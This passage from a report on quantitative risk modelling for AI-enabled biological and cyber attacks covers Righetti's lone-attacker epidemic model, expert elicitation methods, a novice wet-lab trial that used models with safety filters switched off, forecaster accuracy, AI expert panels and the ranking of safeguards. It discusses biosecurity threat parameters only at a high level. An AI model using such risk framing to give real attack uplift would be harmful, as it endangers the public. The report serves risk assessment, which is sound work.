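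Murray and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that would matter a great deal for mass-casualty events. Their model does not link the number of actors to the chance of success, although more people might try if success became more likely. Their estimates also reflect experts' uncertainty about the average harm rather than the full range of possible harms. This probably understates the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, so they recommend modelling those events separately.

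### A model of lone attackers

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, has published a full numerical model of one biological scenario. It covers attacks by individuals, or groups of up to five, who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least capable actors today, so AI could make a bigger difference to what they can do.

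The model multiplies six parameters:

- **A**, the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
- **L**, the share of them who could do the laboratory work;
- **O**, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, including detection;
- **R**, the share who would try in a given year;
- **E**, the probability that an attack grows into an epidemic;
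- **D**, the number of deaths if it does.

The first four parameters vary between specialists (people with doctorates in laboratory biology), graduates (people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) and others (everyone else). Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people and the deaths in an epidemic, moderate for operational success, and poor for the other three.

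The main AI scenario is based on the results of two hypothetical trials. In one, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task within three months. In the other, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The scenario assumes that nobody has yet added safeguards in response. The table gives the scenario's results and those of 11 reviewers, with 90% ranges in brackets.

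| | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' median probability | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers' median deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

On Righetti's central figures, the AI help turns a once-in-670-years event into a once-in-a-century one.

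The estimated number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are graduates or others, and Righetti assumes they are much less likely than specialists to attempt an attack.

A second scenario adds AI help in finding more dangerous pathogens. The annual probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to about 52,000 a year. Almost all of the increase in expected deaths comes from raising the assumed deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Reporting only the probability of an attack would therefore miss most of the difference between the two scenarios.

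### Repeating the calculation

Anyone can check the main result by hand, but the label on one row of the summary table is misleading. It describes O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the row gives the share who overcome the obstacles. Righetti defines O that way in the body of the report and calls it a success rate in the detailed table. He gives specialists the highest figure because he thinks they are better able to overcome the obstacles.

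The table below uses the body's figures for O, which are 65% for specialists and 26% for the other two groups. The last column is the product of A, L, O and R. Where two numbers appear, the second is for the AI scenario.

| Group | People (A) | Laboratory success (L) | Operational success (O) | Would try, per million per year (R) | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 65% | 0.3 | 0.59% → 1.17% |
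| Graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.16% → 3.43% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05% → 1.04% |
| Total | | | | | 0.79% → 5.64% |

For graduates at baseline, for example, the calculation is 20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03/1,000,000 = 0.00156, or 0.16%. Multiplying the totals by the 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic gives 0.16% a year without AI help and 1.1% with it. Both are close to the published medians.

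The summary table has slightly different values for O, 67% for specialists and 33% for everyone else. These give a risk of 0.17% at baseline and 1.4% in the AI scenario. Misreading them as failure rates halves the specialists' contribution and doubles everyone else's. At baseline the two errors happen to cancel, so the risk is still 0.17% and can't be used to detect the mistake. In the AI scenario, graduates and others contribute most of the risk, so the misreading raises it to 2.4%.

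For people without doctorates, the report puts this parameter at 50% in one passage and 26% in the detailed table. With 50%, the central values would be 0.20% and 2.0%.

### Why a simulation gives a different answer

The hand calculation uses one central value for each parameter. Righetti gives each parameter a range and combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every parameter, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this 100,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

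For specialists, the simulation gives a yearly chance of attack between 0.02% and 6%. Multiplying the low ends of all four parameters together, and then the high ends, would give 0.0024% to 60%, which is so wide that it provides almost no information. The simulation's range is narrower because it accounts for how unlikely it is that all four parameters are at their low ends at once. If they are independent, the chance that all four fall in their lowest 5% is about 1 in 160,000.

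The ranges are also skewed. Most roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. The high values pull the average above the median. If an analyst multiplies the central values, the product generally won't equal the median of the simulated answers, because some of those values are closer to averages than to medians.

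To illustrate the effect, suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, so its median is 10 and its average is 37. Multiplying two such independent quantities gives nine equally likely outcomes, with a median of 100 and an average of 1,369. Adding the quantities causes a different problem. Their medians add up to 20, but the median of the nine possible sums is 101, because at least one quantity is 100 in five of the nine cases. A model that adds up three skewed groups is subject to both effects.

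In Righetti's model, the discrepancy is small for the probability of an epidemic but larger for deaths. Multiplying the central probabilities by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 with the AI help. These are twice the published figures, mainly because the 2.5 million is an average over a range from 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that as its 90% range has an average of about 2.7 million but a median of 1 million.

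The published figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are therefore medians of an uncertain expected toll. Strictly, expected harm is an average over all sources of uncertainty, including the parameters, and it would be higher. If the results are roughly lognormal, with the published medians and widths, the averages are about four times as large, at around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with the AI help. These averages depend heavily on the extreme values, which are the hardest to estimate. That is a reason to report medians, but a cost-benefit calculation that requires an average should not use them.

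The wide ranges also make the increase look less certain than it is within the model. The baseline range for the probability of an epidemic goes up to 1.4% and the range for the AI scenario starts at 0.15%, so the two overlap, but much of the uncertainty is common to both scenarios. If very few people want to cause an epidemic, for example, both probabilities are low. Righetti estimates the increase itself at about one percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10.

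Murray and colleagues also use Monte Carlo simulation. In each run they take all the parameters from one expert's estimates, because an expert who is pessimistic about one stage may be pessimistic about the others. If they drew each parameter separately, high and low estimates would partly offset one another, as they did in the loss-of-control model described earlier, and the results would seem more precise than they are.

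### What drives the result

The trial in the main scenario measures laboratory success only for graduates. Righetti infers the other changes from that result. If AI can help graduates this much, he assumes, it will also double the success rate of specialists. The success rate of others rises about tenfold. He also doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, since people might be more willing if they knew that AI had improved their chances. Adding the changes one at a time to the central values shows how much each contributes:

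| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success of graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises for specialists and others | 0.68% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.1% |

The change the trial would measure roughly triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold increase depends on assumptions about people and motives that the trial would not test. Doubling the share of people who try accounts for almost half of the total increase, but there is little evidence for the doubling. One reviewer considered raising this parameter but decided that was too speculative.

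The estimate for operational success does not change, even though the scenario includes AI help with planning. Righetti had already set it higher than he would for the general population, because anyone who manages the laboratory work today is probably unusually capable. With AI help, less capable people would complete that work. He assumes that their lower ability and the AI's help with planning roughly cancel out. This is a sensible use of conditional probability, but it means the second trial has no separate effect on the result.

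The jump in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% may also be too large. The baseline figure allows for people who give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in at least a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Participants in the trial would have three months, a working laboratory and a financial incentive to succeed. If the ten-point gain applied only to attackers who persisted for three months, the average gain would be about three points. Graduates' success rate would then be around 4%, and the central estimate for the whole scenario would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%. People who persisted longer might gain more than ten points, so the true figure could lie in between.

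In Righetti's tests, the parameters interact strongly. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share who try rises, to one in a million per year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Varying one parameter at a time can therefore understate the risk if AI changes more than one.

In this model, the assumption that specialists are ten times as likely as graduates to try has more effect on the ratio of AI-scenario risk to baseline risk than on the risk that AI adds. It makes specialists responsible for 74% of the baseline risk but only 21% of the risk in the AI scenario. Four reviewers thought people with technical training were less inclined to such violence, and two thought they were more inclined. If specialists were only as likely to try as graduates are at baseline, the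 central baseline probability would fall by two-thirds, from 0.16% to 0.05%, while the AI scenario would fall only from 1.1% to 0.9%. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven, but the risk it adds would be slightly smaller.

Much of the uncertainty in the final estimate can come from parameters that AI does not change. Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty in the baseline risk to the share of specialists who would attempt an attack and the severity of the largest epidemics, each of which has a 90% range spanning a factor of 100. A trial of AI help in the laboratory would not narrow either range, so it could greatly improve the estimate of how much AI changes laboratory success and still leave the absolute risk almost as uncertain as before.

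### How far the reviewers agreed

The reviewers were six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. They gave their own values for the parameters and then an overall judgement, which could differ from the model's result. They agreed that the AI help would increase the risk, and their median estimate was a sixfold increase in probability, close to Righetti's sevenfold.

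This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his reasoning and could have anchored on it. The medians also don't show the large disagreements among reviewers. For several parameters, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so at least one reviewer must have been overconfident.

The experts' medians are also somewhat inconsistent with each other. In the main AI scenario, the median probability of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, but median expected deaths rose by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. The two should have risen by the same proportion, because the scenario makes epidemics more likely but not deadlier. The mismatch may arise because each median comes from a different expert, since taking the median answer to each question separately can produce a set of numbers that no single expert believes.

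A larger survey offers a partial check on Righetti's estimates. Its participants gave their forecasts without seeing his, but he used other answers from the same survey to help set his parameters. On the questions he considers closest to his scenario, the median probability rose from 0.3% to about 2% a year. He suggests that the survey's baseline is higher than his because it may include laboratory accidents, which his model leaves out.

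### What the model leaves out

Righetti excludes states, larger organisations, chemical weapons and biological attacks that don't cause epidemics. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at this level of ability. That is reasonable insofar as adding scenarios can only increase the total, but the true figure for the scenario he modelled could be well below his estimate of 1.0%.

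The model mainly covers AI that spreads existing skills to more people. The second scenario involves more dangerous pathogens but the same lone attackers. An AI system that made a well-funded state programme more capable could add a great deal of risk without changing any number in the model. The headline figures also count only deaths, not illness or economic damage.

Neither AI scenario lowers a parameter to reflect defensive uses of AI. Earlier detection could reduce the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (E), and faster vaccine development could reduce the deaths per epidemic (D). Both parameters stay at their baseline values in the main scenario and rise in the second. If AI also improved defences, the marginal risk would be smaller than the published figures. An analyst could model this by lowering E or D, without adding to the six parameters. For example, halving D would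 reduce the main scenario's 14,000 expected deaths a year to 7,000, which is still more than three times the baseline.

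## Where the probabilities come from and how they have fared

Righetti rated the evidence for three of his six parameters as poor. Poor evidence is hard to avoid when modelling an event that has never happened. Analysts can take their numbers from historical records, experiments or expert judgement, and most models use all three.

### What each source can supply

A record with no catastrophes puts an upper limit on the risk, but usually a high one. If the event has a probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. If 80 years of records contain no deliberately caused epidemic of a certain size, the limit is about 3.7% a year, roughly 25 times Righetti's central baseline estimate of 0.15%. As with the early reactors, a clean record does little to distinguish between lower values.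 The chance of 80 such years is 89% if the true risk is 0.15% a year, and 30% if it is ten times as high. These calculations don't account for AI, which was absent for nearly all of the period.

Records are more useful for estimating individual inputs to a model, such as how many people hold a relevant degree or how many died in past epidemics. Even these estimates depend on definitions. Righetti's central figures imply that 89,000 people could carry out an attack without AI, while other published estimates of how many have the necessary skills and materials are around 30,000.

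Experiments can measure how much an AI system changes people's success at a particular stage of an attack if there is a safe task that can stand in for that stage. Experiments can't measure how many people would attempt a mass killing or how many victims would die.

Experts can give a number for any parameter, even one that nobody knows much about. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) concludes that early AI risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement because many of the risks have no precedent.

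### How experts produce a number

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probabilities from people who know a field. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. It usually goes as follows:

1. The analysts define the quantity, state the conditions that apply and give every expert the same evidence.
2. Each expert makes a separate estimate, usually with a range, and writes down the reasons for it.
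3. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments without saying whose they are.
4. The experts revise their estimates. The third and fourth steps repeat until the answers settle.
5. The analysts pool the final estimates into one number or distribution.

Making the first estimates separately keeps experts from anchoring on whoever speaks first, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. A common variant, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), lets the experts talk between two rounds of estimates. They are meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they don't have to reach a consensus.

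The way analysts pool experts' estimates can change the result more than the experts' discussion does. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an event at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 2.2%, which is 22 times as high, almost entirely because of the 10% estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.2%. Analysts can also give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers, but it is hard to find test questions that resemble questions about rare catastrophes.

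Elicitation can also take longer than most AI developers would wait before a release. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five power plants used several hundred experts over several years.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

In SaferAI's method, experts convert benchmark scores into the probabilities in a risk model. Murray and his co-authors tried this in a small pilot before building their full models. They asked about one stage of a cyberattack on a large company: how likely a criminal group was to produce and install working malicious software after getting through the earlier stages. Professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%.

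The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. Its designers measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles that had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success if it were the hardest one their AI could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The researchers averaged the estimates and drew a curve through the averages, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed.

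The estimated probability was 30% to 35% for the AI models of late 2024 and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else in the chain changed, expected harm would rise by 20% to 40% in the first case and by 60% to 160% in the second.

Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two groups of experts who worked separately. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solved hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought solving a self-contained puzzle has little in common with the messy work of a real attack.

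On the second-hardest puzzle, discussion brought the experts' estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. In group A, three experts began with estimates between 40% and 60% and ended between 55% and 60%. In group B, two experts began at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Someone who saw only one group would have had false confidence in its answer. AI multiplies expected harm by 2.3 using group A's final average and by 1.3 using group B's.

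These are very small groups. Seven experts completed the workshop, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. Several participants wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle reliably or only once. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the disagreement. They recommended measuring the stages of an attack more directly, for example with trials that compare people with and without AI.

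### A trial with 153 novices

There were few such trials for biological risks. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence behind two common threat models: chatbots that help people find information and plan an attack, and specialised AI tools that help design harmful biological agents. They considered the research too immature, and often too speculative, to support the popular concern about either. One early study warned that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it did not compare chatbots with an ordinary internet search. The studies that made this comparison found no clear increase in people's ability to plan an attack, and none tested whether anyone could carry out the plan. Peppin and colleagues called for research on the whole chain of steps from idea to harm.

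Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded, to the contrary, that existing models could already guide a motivated user. At the time, neither side could cite a large trial of what novices accomplish in a laboratory.

The first such trial ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks in an equipped laboratory, with goals but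 no instructions. Three formed a core sequence modelling the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better.

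So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across four tasks. On one core task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

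A risk modeller can't simply apply this factor of 1.4 to each laboratory stage. Over three stages it would compound to 2.9, but the same statistical model gave a factor of only 1.3 for the whole core sequence. The AND rule also requires each stage's factor to measure the effect on people who completed the earlier stages, not on everyone who tries.

The trial does bear on Righetti's model, and Righetti was one of its senior authors. His main AI scenario assumed that graduates would gain ten percentage points on a demanding laboratory task. That is just above the trial's interval for the core tasks, so it looks too high for unassisted undergraduates using mid-2025 models. The comparison is loose, though, because Righetti's hypothetical trial lasted three months and graduates might make better use of AI than undergraduates. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials,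 which an attacker would have to obtain.

### What forecasters had expected

The trial also tested the judgement of people who estimate such risks. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives each group's median forecast for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

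| Group | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups overestimated how many people would succeed and how much AI would help. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly chance.

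Which group did best also depends on which number an analyst needs. The virologists badly overestimated both success rates, but the ratio of their two medians is 1.3, close to the 1.3 and 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated with their statistical model. An analyst with a good baseline from another source who needed only the multiplier would have done better with the virologists' forecasts than with the superforecasters'.

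Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

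A small change is reasonable because the trial measured only one part of one route to an outbreak, with AI models that would be three years old by 2028. The forecasters also thought that much of the risk was unrelated to novices. Their median probability for the outbreak was 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. It was 0.3% when they imagined a success rate of 5%, and 1.3% when they imagined 50%. These medians are roughly consistent with about a third of the 0.3% rising in proportion to novices' success rate and the rest staying the same.

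They are harder to reconcile with the forecasts that people made before the trial. The median forecasts then were that 27% of the AI group would succeed and that the risk of an outbreak was 0.3%, so a hypothetical success rate of 25% should not have more than doubled the risk. The hypothetical result involved a bigger gap between the two groups, and medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's beliefs. But the mismatch suggests that many people's forecasts of the overall risk were only loosely related to their forecasts about its parts.

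The individual forecasts also varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, a factor of 200 apart. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. It is unclear how much of that narrowing was due to evidence and how much to forecasters moving towards the group.

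### The opposite error

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving problems in virology experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

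The two errors concern different steps in the same argument. People in one survey expected AI to take longer to do well on a test than it did. People in the other overestimated how much an AI that did well on such tests would help a beginner in the laboratory. The errors could happen to cancel out and give a reasonable estimate of the overall risk, but a safeguard chosen to address one of the steps could still be badly wrong.

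The median expert in the institute's survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people later in 2025, after o3 had reached that level, and their median estimate was 0.3% for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two surveys used partly different kinds of experts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the later estimate did not show the fivefold increase that the earlier experts expected. People may attach too much importance to an achievement while it seems far off, or they may be slow to adjust after it happens, and the surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

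### Why the trial result may already be out of date

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, that four people worked on it for more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check what the results of quicker benchmark tests mean.

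METR also cautions that a trial measures the AI and its users together. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although they could have used photographs to get help with a failing experiment. An attacker with more practice might get more help from the same model. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier AI users did better on the one task with enough successes to check.

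*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' conversations, gives a more specific reason to expect different results from newer models. It looked at one of the core tasks, which began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle.

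Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct one, but then used a wrong one. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% obtained by counting all 56. Many of the wrong choices followed bad advice from the AI, and the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

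Sixty people in the AI group reached this choice. If a newer model had steered all of them correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people (32% of the group) would have completed the task instead of 12 (16%). The true figure would probably be lower, since the 29 who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The calculation covers only one task, but it shows how a trial can seem to show a lasting limit in human skill when part of the problem is a fault that the next model fixes.

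*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, presents the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials. Forecasters who had seen the result expected only a slow increase. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Given the forecasters' record on benchmarks and the errors newer models no longer make, these predictions could easily be too low.

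### Many small questions or one large one

Some AI safety researchers doubt that breaking a risk into stages helps. They would give experts everything known about a new AI model and ask directly for the expected damage. Experts who agree on narrow questions can still disagree strongly about the total, in which case they must disagree about how to combine the answers. A risk model hides that disagreement if the organiser has already chosen its structure.

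A fixed structure can also omit the most important considerations. Attacks might multiply once criminals see that they are profitable, or become less effective as victims improve their defences. Governments might intervene if the damage grew large enough. An expert who thinks about the total can allow for all of this, at least roughly, but one who estimates the success rate at a single stage cannot include it in that estimate.

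People who favor estimating risk in stages reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that studies from the 1980s and 1990s found better estimates when people broke a quantity into parts. They also worry that experts who estimate a total will each imagine a different scenario. Murray's pilot supports this concern, since people interpreted even a question about a single stage in different ways. A total alone also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so modelers can't use it to tell which safeguard would lower the risk most.

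Breaking the question into stages could help or hurt accuracy, and it works well only if people's errors at different stages are largely unrelated. Suppose an expert's estimate for each of six stages is typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5. If they all go in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 64. In the forecasts of the trial, most people erred in the same direction on both success rates, so the errors may not be unrelated in practice.

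The two approaches can be used together, as they were by Righetti's reviewers, who supplied both kinds of estimate. When the estimates differ, the analyst can look for a consideration the model lacks or a stage the expert has misjudged. Choosing between safeguards requires the stages, but a direct estimate is a useful check on whether their product is believable.

### AI models in place of experts

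Lorenz and Fritz propose using AI models as the experts to avoid the cost of human panels. In their version of Delphi, five copies of a model each take on a different professional role, such as malware analyst or intelligence analyst. They make separate estimates and give reasons, another copy summarises the arguments without attribution, and the panel then revises its estimates. An analyst can repeat the exercise cheaply whenever the evidence changes.

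Since nobody can observe the true probability of an attack, the researchers tested the panels on related quantities they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. On three benchmarks, panels built on two leading models were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, so the panels had been using that information.

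Lorenz and Fritz also repeated Murray's pilot with AI panels. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average. A panel built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 points, and one built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8.

That agreement may be circular, because the models were trained on the same kinds of reports and papers that the experts read and may repeat the field's common assumptions. Lorenz and Fritz reduced one form of this problem by choosing two human studies published after their models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The training data would still contain assumptions that were already widespread. Matching the experts is also useful only to the extent that the experts are accurate. A panel that perfectly reproduced the virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial would have predicted a 40% success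 rate with AI, but the actual rate was 5.2%.

A developer that used its own model to estimate the risk from that model or its successor would face another kind of circularity, because the same error about what AI can do could affect both the system under assessment and the assessment. Using several developers' models would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

The panellists' professional backgrounds add little diversity. In a repeat of a larger ransomware study, the estimates of panellists built on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after the summary. When the same panellist was built on different models, its estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. In the benchmark tests, the panellists' own ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. Feeding one panel's final spread into a Monte Carlo simulation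 would give a much too narrow range for the total risk. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

AI panels are already useful for finding flaws in a question. In the ransomware study, the panels gave strangely low figures for the harm per attack. Their written reasoning showed that most panellists had multiplied the average ransom by the share of victims who pay, although the question concerned only the victims who do. After the researchers reworded the question, the estimate from GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. Correcting a question this way before a human panel meets would save the panel's expensive time, even if the AI panel's numbers were wrong.

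## How a model ranks safeguards at different stages

Once every stage has a probability, an analyst can represent a safeguard by changing the numbers it would affect and recalculating the risk. The difference between the two results is the safeguard's benefit. The invented attack has only four stages, so this can be done by hand. The stages succeed with probabilities of 0.5 (planning), 0.19 (materials), 0.05 (production) and 0.4 (release), and the expected number of deaths is 38 a year.

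### Halving any stage halves the risk

Suppose a safeguard in a pure AND chain lowers the success rate at stage i by a fraction f, so that pᵢ becomes (1 − f)pᵢ. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the factor (1 − f) can move to the front:

new risk = p₁ × … × (1 − f)pᵢ × … × pₙ = (1 − f) × old risk

Halving the chance of success at any one stage (planning, materials, production or release) cuts expected deaths from 38 to 19. Halving the number of attempts or the deaths per success has the same effect, because the model multiplies all these factors to calculate expected deaths. Two safeguards in the chain therefore differ only in the proportional reduction each can achieve and in what it costs.

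Out of 100,000 attempts, halving the success rate at planning would stop 25,000 more people at that stage, while halving it at release would stop 95 more. Both measures would prevent 95 successful attacks, because all but 95 of the 25,000 would have failed later anyway. An agency that judged its programmes by the number of plots stopped would still rate the planning measure more than 250 times as effective as the release measure.

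A safeguard's position in the chain can still affect its cost, because an early measure has to cover many people who would never have succeeded, and often people who have no bad intentions.

The rule also assumes that the other probabilities stay the same. If a planning safeguard mainly stops the least capable attackers, those who remain will succeed at production more than 5% of the time, so the risk will fall by less than half.

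### A fixed cut in percentage points

The stage does matter if a safeguard takes a fixed number of percentage points off the chance of success. The table shows the effect of taking off one point at each stage.

| Stage | Change | Fall in total risk | Expected deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% → 49% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Materials | 19% → 18% | 5.3% | 2.0 |
| Production | 5% → 4% | 20% | 7.6 |
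| Release | 40% → 39% | 2.5% | 1.0 |

One point is worth most at the bottleneck, because it is a larger share of a small number.

An inspection that catches half of the attackers who pass through it reduces the chance of success proportionally, while removing help from AI is closer to subtracting percentage points. If AI had raised success at production from 5% to 10%, refusals that removed all of that help would subtract five points and halve the risk. If AI had instead raised success at planning from 50% to 55%, removing those five points would lower the risk by only about 9%.

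Ranking safeguards by the proportion they cut from a stage's success rate is also less sensitive to errors in the estimated rates than ranking them by percentage points. A measure that cuts the success rate at one stage by 60% is better than an equally expensive one that cuts it at another stage by 30%, even if the analyst's estimate for production is wrong by a factor of ten. The same error could change a ranking by percentage points. If the true success rate at production were 50%, a one-point cut there would be worth no more than a one-point cut at planning.

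Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument about whole models. Two models can give very different figures for annual damage and still both rank safeguard A above B and B above C. They suggest that this shared ranking may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. They also recommend checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A stable order is reassuring about the inputs, but this check can't detect a mistake in the structure that all the calculations share.

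### The standard importance measures

Reactor analysts use standard formulas, called importance measures, to calculate how much the total risk depends on one part of a tree. The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms lists five in common use, and the table defines four of them. R is the current risk, R(0) is the risk if a given event never happens, and R(1) is the risk if it always happens. In a reactor model, the event is usually the failure of a component. In an attack model, it is the attacker's success at a stage, so R(0) represents a perfect safeguard and R(1) represents no barrier.

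| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | R(1) − R(0) | How quickly does the risk change as this probability changes? |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | (R − R(0)) / R | What share of the risk would a perfect safeguard here remove? |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R(0) | By what factor would a perfect safeguard here lower the risk? |
| Risk achievement worth | R(1) / R | By what factor would the risk rise if this barrier disappeared? |

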